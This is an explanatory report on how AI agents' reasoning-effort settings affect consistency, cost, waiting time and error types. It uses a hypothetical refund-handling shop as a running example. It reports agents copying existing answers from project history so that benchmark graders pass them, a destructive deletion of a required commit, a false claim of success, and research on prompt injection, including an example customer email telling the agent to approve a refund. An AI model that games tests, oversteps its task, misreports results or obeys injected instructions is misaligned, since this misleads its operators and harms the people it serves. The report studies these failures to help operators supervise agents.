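Sun and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in a footnote, where they say that reversals persist "at rates comparable to chance". The footnote deserves more weight than their claim in the abstract that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved", because a second run at the same effort could also frequently fail on tasks that the first run solved.

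The shop needs that second run for comparison. Suppose that at high effort its agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of the 200 old requests. Two runs at high would then disagree on about 36 of them, 18 in each direction. If the engineer runs the requests once at medium and finds 18 new failures and 18 new successes, the change of level may have had no effect. The shop already has eight runs of every request at high, so it can count how often they disagree with one another before it attributes any difference to the setting.

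The DeepSWE data also give the strongest evidence that effort helps on average. From low to xhigh effort, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds rose from 2.8% to 70.6% for Luna, from 34.7% to 72.0% for Terra, from 43.8% to 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 59.6% to 79.9% for Sol. Luna gained far less on Terminal-Bench, so a benchmark of short tasks can badly understate how much an agent loses at low effort on long ones.

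### Consistency

A higher average doesn't have to mean steadier behavior. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the two separately. Their score for outcome consistency starts from each task's success rate p̂ over repeated runs and averages one quantity over all the tasks:

C = average of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

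The two agents described earlier both average 90%, but one has the same chance of success on every request and the other always fails the same tenth of them. If the shop's agent behaved like the first at high effort and like the second at medium, failing every late parcel, lowering the effort from high to medium would raise its consistency from 0.64 to 1 and would also raise its pass^8. Medium would be the more reliable setting by both measures, but every customer with a late parcel would get the wrong answer. However, the shop can find a failure that happens every time and send those requests to a person, which it can't do with failures scattered at random.

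In the real data, Luna at low effort solved only five of the 113 DeepSWE tasks even once in four runs. It failed the other 108 every time, so its consistency score must be at least 108/113, or about 0.96, even though it almost never succeeded. A consistency score should be read alongside the success rate, especially when an operator compares effort levels, because lowering the effort can raise consistency by turning occasional successes into failures on every run.

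How effort affects the consistency of current agents is mostly unknown. Sun and colleagues' own agentic benchmarks have one run per task and effort level, and He and colleagues also ran each combination once, so neither set of results can distinguish an agent with inconsistent results from one that reliably fails certain tasks. The four DeepSWE runs would allow a rough estimate for five models, but Sun and colleagues use them to count tasks solved at least once (pass@4), while a shop would need the number solved in all four runs (pass^4).

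## What does effort do to waiting time and cost?

Raising effort increases an agent's cost much more reliably than it increases its success rate. The cost rises because the model writes more tokens in each call and the agent often makes more calls, each of which sends the whole history of the task through the model again. Waiting time also grows, but how much depends heavily on which wait the operator measures.

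### Two ways to a larger bill

Sun and colleagues separated cost from success by looking at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort turned out to be unnecessary. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for one of these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

Input tokens, the text the model reads, account for $0.43 of that $0.97 increase. Their cost went from $0.17 to $0.60, and a rough calculation shows why it grew faster than the number of calls. Suppose each call adds h tokens to the history. The first call reads h tokens, the second reads 2h, and so on, so n calls read this many in total:

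total input = h × n(n + 1) / 2

That comes to about 115h for 14.7 calls and 418h for 28.4, or 3.6 times as much input for less than twice the calls. The actual input charge rose 3.5 times. (The close match is partly luck, because the formula ignores the fixed prompt and the discount for repeated input.)

These figures come from the version of the benchmark that still contained the correct fix, and Sol used some of its extra calls to look it up. In the corrected version, all eight models still cost 1.8 to 25.6 times as much at their highest effort level as at their lowest. On the long DeepSWE tasks, going from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 4.2 for Sol and 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. Input made up at least 69% of the DeepSWE bill at every level, while reasoning tokens, where the data included them, made up at most 15%.

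Tasks that a model solves at every level are easier than average, so they show effort at its least useful. On harder tasks the extra money can buy successes. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 on the 50 hardest tasks of a coding benchmark, FrontierCode. It solved 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at max for $19.00. Each additional solved task therefore cost about $70:

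(19.00 − 5.35) / (0.309 − 0.115) ≈ $70

Max effort is worth its price if a solved task is worth $100 to the operator, but not if it is worth $50. The last step up in effort often brings the least improvement per dollar. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, going to max raised Claude Fable 5.1's cost by 46% and its score by half a point, which is within the benchmark's noise.

In one test, explicitly setting Claude Sonnet 5's effort to high cost more than leaving the setting blank, even though Anthropic documents high as the model's default. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, sent the model the 30 AIME 2026 problems five times each under both settings. The explicit requests cost about one cent more per call (interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents), and 8.7 cents per correct answer instead of 7.7. The two should cost the same, so either the requests differed in some other way or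 the gap is a fluke.

### Why switching reasoning off can cost more

Turning reasoning off removes the charge for reasoning tokens, but an agent may take more steps to compensate. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call with reasoning off produced little output, but the longer history raised the input charge from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task, and the total cost was 4.58 times that at low effort.

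When an agent makes a decision in a single call, it can't take extra steps, so switching reasoning off does save money. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on simulated laboratory decisions, each made in one call. A decision cost about $0.00031 with thinking off and $0.00055 with thinking at low effort, but the decisions were much worse without thinking. They fell short of the best possible choice by an average of 0.268 points with thinking off and 0.057 with it on, where accepting a good sample earns 1 point and accepting a bad one loses 1.

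The refund shop's agent works in many steps, so its operator can't assume that the setting with the least reasoning is the cheapest.

### Where Kimi K3's extra tokens went

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tracked the extra tokens across whole trajectories. They used Kimi K3 because its full reasoning is visible, and ran it at four effort settings on the same tasks from four benchmarks, covering customer service, software repair and general tool use. The table compares each setting with the next lower one.

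| Step | Change in output tokens | Success rate | Extra tokens spent on tasks with unchanged outcomes | Extra tokens spent on failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none to low | −1.48 million | slightly higher | – | – |
| low to high | +0.99 million | 69.7% to 78.4% | 69% | 27% |
| high to max | +0.80 million | no measurable gain | 81% | 12% |

The remaining 4% and 7% presumably went to lost tasks. For tasks that K3 solved at both high and max effort, the max runs cost 1.62 times as much. The "none" row should be read with some caution because "none" isn't one of K3's official levels, and it's unclear what the model received in those runs.

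Most of the extra reasoning was not padding. Zeng and colleagues had another language model mark unnecessary text in each trajectory, such as restated facts and repeated lookups. K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens at max as at low, and the judge model considered 66% of the reasoning at max useful. On tasks solved at both high and max, it marked nearly the same share of all output as waste (23.7% at high and 24.9% at max). So the agent at max mostly did more work to reach the same result, and each part of that work looked reasonable.

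On the customer service tasks, which resemble the shop's, K3 took about as many turns at every effort level but reasoned more within each turn as effort rose. On the software repairs, it took more turns. Zeng and colleagues also sorted the reasoning into eight kinds of work. With more effort, the kind whose share grew most was checking results on software repairs, looking things up in customer service, and interpreting tool results on the other two benchmarks. The share for deriving conclusions from information already at hand stayed level or fell on every benchmark. The mix of visible actions changed comparatively little.

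The harness can affect the amount of reasoning as much as the effort level does. At one fixed effort level, K3 produced more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another on the same tasks.

### Savings from stored input

Much of an agent's bill is for repeated input, so the shop may be able to save money without changing effort. Vendors charge much less for input that they have stored from an earlier request. Martin reports that on the retail part of τ²-bench, another customer service test, about 93% of the prompt could be stored, and storing it cut the cost of running Claude Opus 5.5 by about 73% with no change in the pass rate. On SWE-bench Verified, where the prompts were already stored, medium effort and shorter replies together saved about 24%. These are a vendor's own tests, and a shop that already uses stored input won't save another 73%. But storing input doesn't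 change the agent's reasoning, so it requires much less retesting than changing effort.

Changing effort mid-task undoes this saving on most Claude models, but not on Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. For the models that lose the saving, Martin recommends changing effort when the harness is already rewriting the history, for example to shorten it.

### Three kinds of waiting

Effort affects three kinds of waiting time differently. A person using a chat window notices how long the answer takes to begin, someone who has handed over a whole task cares when it is finished, and an operator with a deadline has to worry about the rare request that takes far longer than usual.

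The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures the first two. According to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, "time to first answer token" includes the model's thinking, and "time per task" counts the time spent generating tokens, without the initial delay or overhead. Artificial Analysis' page on GPT-6 Astra gave these figures on 23 November 2026, when OpenAI had already released a newer version of the model:

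| Effort | Score on the firm's index | Time to first answer token | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 3 s | 3.1 min |
| medium | 52 | 6 s | 6.6 min |
| high | 55 | 37 s | 8.0 min |
| xhigh | 55 | 97 s | 9.4 min |
| max | 57 | 200 s | 19.2 min |

Going from high to medium effort, as the shop plans to, cuts the wait for the first word by more than four fifths but the time per task by less than a fifth. A chat product would feel much faster, but a customer emailing about a refund would hardly notice. The first wait is the one users complain about, and long waits at high effort led Anthropic to lower the default effort in its coding tool, Claude Code.

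The third kind of wait is the occasional slow response, which averages hide. In the laboratory study by Barazandeh and colleagues, the median response from Claude Haiku 5.5 took 0.88 seconds with thinking off and 2.06 seconds at low effort. But one response in a hundred took longer than 8.6 seconds at low effort, and longer than 14.2 seconds at high, with no detectable improvement in the decisions. Those times are for single calls, and if an agent makes twelve independent calls per refund, about 11% of refunds will include at least one call that slow (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

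Slow responses also aren't a random sample. With adaptive thinking, the model reasons longer on some cases than on others, and those tend to be the cases where reasoning helps. Barazandeh and colleagues imposed a deadline of 2.1 seconds, after which the system rejected the sample by default. At low effort, 45% of the answers arrived in time, and nearly all of these used no thinking tokens. They were worth 0.05 points more than the default on average, while the late ones would have been worth 0.25. An operator who multiplied the on-time rate by the average value of all answers would expect a gain of 0.073 per decision, but the system delivered only 0.023:

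- expected: 0.4525 × 0.1605 ≈ 0.073
- delivered: 0.4525 × 0.0509 ≈ 0.023

Part of the gap between the expected and actual gain came from mixing easy and hard kinds of decision. But even within groups of similar decisions, the expected gain was twice the actual gain, and a smaller repeat with new cases also found that the gain was overestimated. If the shop's harness refuses a refund whenever the agent runs out of time, most of the cases it cuts off will be disputes about late parcels, and the shop won't be able to see this from the agent's accuracy or average speed.

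Operators who run models on their own hardware also face delays when they handle many requests at once. In the same study, raising the number of simultaneous requests to one graphics processor from 8 to 56 tripled its total output, but the share of answers written with thinking on that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

### Putting a price on waiting

Sun and colleagues add waiting time to the bill by treating it as paid working time:

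full cost = API bill + w × N / (3600 × r)

Here N is the number of tokens the model generates, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage, for which the paper uses the US average of $33.54. Dividing N by r gives the wait in seconds, and dividing that by 3600 converts it to hours.

For GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it always solved, the API bill was $1.24 and the full cost was $4.62. The other $3.38, or 73% of the total, was the value of about six minutes of someone's time. By this measure, comparing effort levels on API price alone leaves out most of the cost.

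The formula assumes that someone sits idle while the model works. That may be nearly true for a programmer who needs the result before continuing, but it's false for the refund shop, where the agent works through a queue of emails and nobody is paid to watch. The shop can set w close to zero and treat slow replies as a customer service issue. The formula also leaves out the time that tools take to run, so its figure is too low when someone is waiting.

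### Laddering

An operator doesn't have to choose one level for every task. Laddering tries the cheap level first:

1. Run the task at the lowest reasoning level.
2. Check the result with something other than the agent, such as a set of software tests.
3. If it passes, stop.
4. If it fails, start again from scratch at the highest level and pay for both attempts.

Sun and colleagues combined their saved runs to calculate what this would have achieved. On Terminal-Bench, it would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% with xhigh on every task to 88.6%, while lowering cost by 17.4%. (The 83.0% is slightly above the 82.0% given earlier for Sol, apparently because this comparison leaves out one task.) Kimi K3 would have gone from 73.0% to 84.3% at 30.5% lower cost. All eight models would have solved more tasks, but four would also have cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash at 88.3%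 more.

The higher success rates are less impressive than they look, because laddering gets two attempts and the fixed level gets one. In this calculation it can't lose, since it keeps every success of both levels. A fairer comparison gives both policies a second attempt after a failure, which Sun and colleagues could do with the repeated DeepSWE runs:

| Model | Laddering: success | Laddering: cost per task | Two tries at the top level: success | Two tries at the top level: cost per task |
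|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.1% | $0.31 | 70.6% | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.6% | $1.69 | 72.0% | $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8% | $3.80 | 79.9% | $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.0% | $10.99 | 64.2% | $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.5% | $5.50 | 61.5% | $6.14 |

Laddering solved fewer tasks than the top effort level (xhigh, or max for GLM-5.2) for every model. For Sol, it lowered the solve rate by three percentage points and cut the cost by 37%, which many operators would accept. Luna's solve rate fell by more than 13 points because its first attempt at low effort almost never succeeds on these tasks.

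Whether laddering saves money over a single run at the top level depends on how often the cheap attempt works. If a retry costs as much as an average run at the top level, laddering is cheaper when

cost at low / cost at top < success rate at low

If a low-effort attempt costs a quarter as much as a high-effort one, trying low effort first and retrying failures at high effort saves money when the first attempt succeeds more than 25% of the time. In practice the success rate has to be higher, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be hard and therefore expensive to retry.

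The harder condition is the check in step 2. Sun and colleagues used the benchmark's own grader, which knows the right answer. The shop has no such grader for refunds. Suppose that low effort gets 80% of requests right, high effort gets 90% right, even on the requests that low effort failed, and a check catches a share d of the wrong decisions without rejecting any correct ones. Then laddering's success rate is

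0.80 + 0.20 × d × 0.90

Laddering succeeds on 98% of requests if the check is perfect, but on only 89% if the check catches half the errors, which is worse than running everything at high effort. The check has to catch about 56% of errors for laddering to match the success rate of high effort, and more if the requests that fail at low effort are also difficult at high effort.

Starting again also works only if the first attempt can be discarded. That is true of a failed software repair but not of a refund that has reached the customer's account, so the shop would have to hold every payment until the check had passed. Customers with difficult cases would wait for two full attempts.

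### Letting the model pick its own level

If a model could recognize a hard task from its description, it could go straight to the right level and skip the failed attempt. Sun and colleagues tested this approach, which they call self-routing. They showed each model the task and its available levels, told it that longer thinking is slower and costs more, and asked it to choose the lowest level that would be enough. Each model made this choice at low effort (high for GLM-5.2), without starting the task.

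Self-routing had no consistent advantage over picking effort levels at random. In one of its better results, with Kimi K3 on the original SWE-Bench Pro, it matched the 79.5% success rate of random choice and cost 3.1% less.

A likely reason is that the description often doesn't show how hard the task is. An email that says "my parcel came late, I'd like my money back" looks routine. The agent discovers the dispute only after looking up the order date and reading the policy, when the effort level is already fixed. Adaptive thinking partly avoids this problem because the model decides again on each turn how much to think.

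Some of the difference between levels is also due to chance, which no description could reveal. Sun and colleagues compared self-routing with an ideal router that picks, in hindsight, the cheapest level that succeeded. With only one run per level, that router's results include lucky runs, so the gap between it and a real router overstates how much choosing a level in advance could improve.

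## Which errors go with low effort, and which with high effort?

At low effort, agents tend to leave out steps, such as a search or a check, or stop too soon. At high effort, they tend to take extra steps, and some of these cause errors, such as copying an existing answer or deleting something they should have kept. Two effort levels can therefore have the same success rate but need different supervision. The evidence is good for a few kinds of error on a few models, but limited for the errors that matter most for safety.

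### Skipped steps

Anthropic warns that with a long agent prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip searches and checks or to finish too soon. It recommends high effort when the agent has to follow instructions strictly. It gives no error rates with this advice.

These errors are hard to see in the agent's replies. Suppose the shop's prompt tells the agent to open the courier's tracking page whenever a customer disputes the delivery date. An agent that skips this step can still write a polite reply that quotes the order date and the refund policy correctly. The customer and the shop's manager would both find the reply reasonable, and only the log would show that the agent never opened the page.

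Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, describes something similar at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents. Its system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 to reason thoroughly and explained when and how to search the web. At low effort the model effectively ignored these instructions, and medium was the lowest level at which it followed them. This is only an anecdote, since Mühlbacher gives no counts, and Anthropic has since released several newer Opus models. It's still useful, because an engineer whose agent ignores its prompt will probably rewrite the prompt, even when the cause is the effort setting. Claude reads its effort level as part of its input, so the model was in effect getting conflicting instructions to be thorough and to be brief.

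*SWE-Test* (2026) sorts an agent's failures by type at each effort level, which few tests do. The agent has to find flaws in software by predicting an input that would expose them. The benchmark separates navigation failures from construction failures, which apparently means failing to reach the right part of the code and failing to build the right input. With GLM-5.1 running in Claude Code and getting feedback on its attempts, the results of 60 trials per level were:

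| Effort | Navigation failures | Construction failures | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 13 | 32 | 15 |
| medium | 10 | 33 | 17 |
| high | 14 | 23 | 23 |

All of the improvement from low to high effort came from construction. If the shop's agent behaved like this, more effort would improve its decisions once it had the right records, but wouldn't help it find them. With this few trials, though, the pattern could be chance. It was also less clear when the agent got no feedback, where both kinds of failure fell a little from low to high and medium did slightly worse than low.

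### Quitting and running out of steps

An agent at low effort can also fail by doing too much. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 28 tools with random names such as "fn_x9" and no descriptions, so an agent has to try each tool to find out what it does. Each episode consists of five tasks in a row, such as finding a corrupted log file and submitting its ID. The agent has 100 actions per task and can end the episode at any time. In a harder version, called drift, seven of the tools swap names between tasks.

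They ran two models at different effort levels, with 20 episodes for each combination:

| Model | Tool names | Completed at low | Completed at high | How the failures at low ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | fixed | 11 | 20 | quit in all 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | drifting | 2 | 18 | quit in all 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | fixed | 17 | 20 | ran out of actions in all 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | drifting | 12 | 20 | ran out of actions in all 8 |

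The gains from effort are large, particularly for Gemini, but the same setting produced opposite errors in the two models. Gemini gave up early, while Claude kept going until the benchmark stopped it. An operator used to watching for early stopping on one model could miss the other error after switching models. The two errors also need different safeguards. A harness can detect that an agent has quit and restart it, but an agent that repeats itself needs a limit on repeated calls.

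Running out of actions also raises token use per solved task. With drifting names, Claude at low effort made 164 calls per episode to tools it had already explored, compared with 134 at medium and 132 at high. It used 13,274 output tokens per solved task at low effort, more than at medium (9,741) or high (11,652).

Higher effort made Claude's search less wasteful, but it didn't lead Claude to a better method, although the benchmark has one. Suppose tools A, B and C used to look up orders, open the tracking page and show the refund policy. After a drift each tool has moved along by one name, so order lookup is now B, the tracking page is C and the policy is A. The agent needs to look up an order:

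1. It calls A and gets the policy. The policy used to be C, so it tries C next.
2. C opens the tracking page, which used to be B, so it tries B.
3. B looks up the order.

Toh and colleagues call this cycle tracing. With seven names in the loop, it takes at most six extra calls to find a tool. Each task needs four of the 28 tools, so the average number of extra calls per task is

(1 − C(21,4) / C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25

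where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k tools from n. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the four needed tools has moved.

Claude used 8.9 times as many extra actions as this at low effort, 7.4 times as many at medium and 7.5 times as many at high. After it noticed that a name had changed, it tried the next name in the chain within three actions 14.0% of the time at low effort, 11.9% at medium and 14.1% at high. It would have done so 10.6% of the time by picking at random among the names it knew.

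Claude's results suggest that it used much the same method at every level and carried it out more carefully at the higher ones. More reasoning reduced its repeated calls and eliminated its failures, which doesn't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that more reasoning "only amplifies" the agents' brute-force search. The test is artificial, since real tools usually have meaningful names that are rarely swapped. An agent working with an undocumented internal system may be in a similar position, but the shop's agent mostly isn't, because it has only a handful of well-described tools.

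### Looking up the answer

The clearest error that becomes more common with effort is reading the correct fix in a project's history, which agents could do in SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol did this on 7 of the 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and on 33 (75.0%) at xhigh. Sun and colleagues reran the benchmark because of this error.

In one example, Sol solved the same task with reasoning off and at xhigh. With reasoning off, it wrote a fix based on the problem description and the code, which took 15 calls and cost $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work and then searched the project's entire history. It found the official fix, copied it over its own file, ran the tests that came with the official fix and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. This took 27 calls and cost $1.00. The grader counted both runs as successes.

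In the corrected version, which had no history and allowed network access only to approved sources of software packages, Sol's success rate at xhigh dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. It lost eight tasks and gained none, which would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.008). At low effort, the number of tasks it solved fell only from 27 to 26. Raising effort from low to xhigh therefore seemed to help Sol solve seven more tasks in the original version, but it solved 26 at both settings in the corrected version.

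The other models probably did something similar, although Sun and colleagues report look-up rates only for Sol. Across all eight models, the correction lowered success by an average of about 2 percentage points at the lowest reasoning level and about 20 points at the highest. Some of the larger drop may occur because the network block also cuts off legitimate documentation, which agents may consult more at high effort.

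Whether this counts as an error depends on the job. Programmers normally read a project's history, and an operator who just wants the bug fixed may be glad that the agent found an existing fix. But a test score earned this way doesn't measure whether the agent can work out a fix itself. A new bug has no existing fix to find, so an agent that earned its score by looking up answers will do worse in use than in testing.

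The shop could easily make this mistake. It tested its agent on 200 old refund requests, and its order system may show how the staff settled each one. If so, the agent at high effort may have looked up the old decisions and copied them, and the 90% success rate would be too high for new requests. At medium effort, the success rate might also drop because the agent looks up fewer old decisions, even if it decides refunds equally well. The shop should hide the old outcomes before it compares the two levels.

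### Checking against the wrong requirement

Agents at higher effort also check their own work more. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the agents' steps in samples of 30 tasks from each agentic benchmark, then counted the checks, such as running a test or comparing a result with the expected one. On the corrected software repairs, all eight models checked more at their highest effort level than at their lowest, both on tasks they passed at the two levels and on tasks they failed at the two levels.

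On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both effort levels, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. So most of the additional checking went to tasks it already passed at the lower level. This comparison can't show whether extra checks rescued any tasks, because it leaves out those that failed at the lower level and passed at the higher one.

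Two runs show how checking can fail. In a Terminal-Bench task called dna-insert, Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement. The grader found that it didn't, and Sol's low-effort run passed. In another task, sanitize-git-repo, which involved cleaning up a software project, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at max effort than at its lower level. But it also rewrote the project's history, which removed a commit (a saved version of the code) that the grader required it to preserve. The lower-effort run left the history alone and passed.

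A self-check compares the work with the agent's own understanding of the requirement. If that understanding is wrong, repeated checks can give the same wrong answer. The clean-up case is more worrying for an operator because the extra work destroyed something. For example, the shop's agent might handle a duplicate order by cancelling it. At higher effort, it might also tidy up the customer's account, then check carefully that the clean-up was complete.

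Each of these is a single run, so neither shows that high effort makes the error more likely. They do show that many checks in a log aren't evidence that the result is right. An independent check has to encode the requirement, as a harness rule that forbids deleting records does.

### Overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it stops helping, and "inverse scaling" for results that get worse as reasoning increases. Cuadron and colleagues documented overthinking in software engineering agents in *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), before most current effort settings existed. Tests on 2026 models have found a few signs of inverse scaling, none strong.

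Longer reasoning may distract a model by giving it more chances to use something irrelevant. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested this on 30 scenarios in which a model writes the prompts for a team of agents, using information that includes irrelevant material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 let such material into its prompts in 23.3% of cases at low effort and 40.0% at high. GPT-5.5 also let more through at high effort than at medium. Both models had their best pass rates at medium effort. GPT-5.5 scored 63.3% there, against 53.3% at both low and high, and Claude scored 16.7%, against 0.0% at low and 6.7% at high.

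If these percentages count scenarios, Claude's increase is from 7 to 12 out of 30, which could easily be chance. The task also differs from the shop's, because the model writes prompts and takes no actions. Still, a refund email can contain plenty of detail that has no bearing on a 30-day limit, such as a long account of a ruined birthday. A shop could add such details to old requests and check whether the decisions change.

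*Reveree* (2026) tests agents on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each step in the apparent decline may be a single task. The two OpenAI agents in the same comparison did best at their highest effort level.

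*Reveree* also concludes that "long runs are failed runs that persist without progress". A long run is therefore a useful warning sign for anyone watching an agent, but this doesn't show that long reasoning causes failure, because agents take longer and fail more often on hard tasks at any effort level. To separate the effect of effort from that of task difficulty, an operator has to run the same tasks at different effort levels, as Sun and colleagues did.

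The top level may also be past the best point for some long-running work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small vending business, at high effort and not at max. (Anthropic had first published this as max and corrected it two days later.)

### Malicious instructions and overstepping

An agent reads text that other people wrote, and some of it may contain instructions meant to control the agent, which is called prompt injection. For example, a customer could add a line to an email telling the shop's agent to approve the refund regardless of policy.

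More effort seems to help slightly against malicious instructions. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), their success rate against GPT-5.6 Terra fell by about two percentage points overall on the main benchmark as effort rose from low to high. An operator shouldn't rely on a difference that small. At any effort level, a shop needs to limit what its agent can pay out without approval.

Reasoning may also change when an agent decides whether to obey a malicious instruction. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) compared open models such as Qwen3-8B with thinking off and on, starting from the same points in a task. It measured the share of the outcome that is already fixed when the model reads the instruction. This share is 1 if some situations always lead the agent to obey and the rest never do, and 0 if every situation leads to the same mix of obeying and resisting. Turning thinking on lowered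 this share by 0.24 in one controlled comparison, with a wide interval from 0.09 to 0.46. Longer output alone doesn't explain the difference, so the paper attributes it to what the model reasons about, but it hasn't tested this causally.

A lower share means that the same email can lead to different outcomes on different runs, not that the agent obeys less often. The shop therefore learns less from a single test per email when the agent reasons than when it doesn't. Most of the runs that ended in obedience discussed the malicious instruction early in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of the runs that resisted it, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first mention would raise many false ones. The study compares thinking on with thinking off in fairly small models, so it's unclear how much of this applies to lowering a frontier model's effort from high to medium.

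Most available comparisons of how often agents act outside their authorized scope are between models rather than effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports in its safety overview that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview doesn't break these results down by effort level, so they don't show whether the improvement holds at low effort.

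Sol's look-up attempts are the closest thing to a measurement by effort level. Even after Sun and colleagues blocked the network, Sol tried to find answers online on 9.1% of the tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. Their description doesn't suggest that Sol was told not to search, so these attempts weren't disobedience. Still, an operator who wants Sol to stay inside certain limits should expect it to run into them more often at xhigh.

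These studies give no comparable figures for false claims of success at each effort level. In the dna-insert run, the agent made a false claim at high effort, probably by mistake. An agent at low effort could just as well claim to have done a check that it had skipped. The shop can measure this itself by comparing what the agent says it did with the tool calls in the log.

### Equal success, different supervision

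On the corrected software repairs, Sol solved 26 of the 44 tasks at both low and xhigh effort, but it tried to look up an answer online on 4 tasks at low and 30 at xhigh. An operator who compared only success rates would miss this difference and choose the cheaper setting. At xhigh, the operator has to decide which sites and records the agent may access and check where its solutions come from. Those precautions matter less at low effort, where it makes more sense to check whether the agent skipped anything.

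The same thing can happen with errors. Suppose the shop's agent gets 20 of 200 requests wrong at both medium and high. At medium, 16 of the errors are skipped steps and 4 are unwanted extra actions, and at high it's the other way around. The shop has a rule in its harness that blocks any decision on a late parcel unless the agent has opened the tracking page. Say this catches 90% of the skipped steps and 10% of the other errors. (These numbers are invented.)

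- At medium the rule catches 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 4 = 14.8 errors, and about 5 get through.
- At high it catches 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 16 = 5.2 errors, and about 15 get through.

With the same agent accuracy and the same rule, three times as many wrong decisions reach customers at high effort as at medium. The shop designed its safeguards for the errors it has seen so far, all at high effort. When it moves to medium, some of those safeguards may have little to catch, while skipped steps go unnoticed. So the shop should read a new sample of failed trajectories at medium, even if the success rate hasn't changed.

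| Error | As effort rises | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a search or check, stopping early | less common | Anthropic on Claude Haiku 5.5 | vendor's advice without figures |
| Ignoring instructions on how to work | less common | Mühlbacher on Claude Opus 4.6 | one firm's anecdote, older model |
| Quitting, or running out of steps | less common | Toh and colleagues, two models | large effect, artificial tools |
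| Looking up an existing answer | more common | Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | large effect, 44 tasks, one run each |
| Extra checks that don't change the result | more common | Sun and colleagues, eight models | consistent across models on software repairs |
| Harmful extra actions | unclear | Sun and colleagues, one GLM-5.2 run | single case |
| Using irrelevant material | possibly more common | *PerspectiveGap*, two models | 30 scenarios, no agent actions |
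| Obeying malicious instructions | slightly less common | *Climbing the Hill*, GPT-5.6 Terra | small effect, one model |
| False claims of success | unknown | Sun and colleagues, one GPT-5.6 Sol run | single case |

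## Can the setting change without the operator noticing?

The shop's engineer changed "high" to "medium" on purpose, but the setting can also change without the operator noticing. A vendor can change the default used when the setting is left blank, the same level name can mean a different amount of reasoning on a new model, and software between the operator and the model can drop the setting before it arrives. Even when the setting stays fixed, the reasoning the model does can vary a great deal. The best-documented case comes from Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

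### Claude Code's five weeks at medium

Anthropic set the default effort to high when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026. Some users complained that the program seemed frozen because the model thought for so long. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, medium effort had shown "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" for most tasks in internal tests. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' allowances last longer.

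Anthropic announced the change and its reasons in a dialog inside Claude Code. Users soon reported that the program felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed at medium. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic restored high as the default. It now calls the original change the wrong tradeoff.

Most users stayed at medium, but we don't know whether they were satisfied with it or hadn't noticed the change. One user wrote on the forum Hacker News that he learned of the new default only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work. A dialog also doesn't help when an agent runs unattended, because nobody is there to read it.

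The change would not have affected the shop if it had used its own harness to call Anthropic's API (the interface programs use to send requests to the model). Claude Code sets its own default effort level and sends it explicitly to the API, so the change did not affect other API customers. However, Anthropic says the problems that spring also affected its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

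### Two other faults that spring

Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

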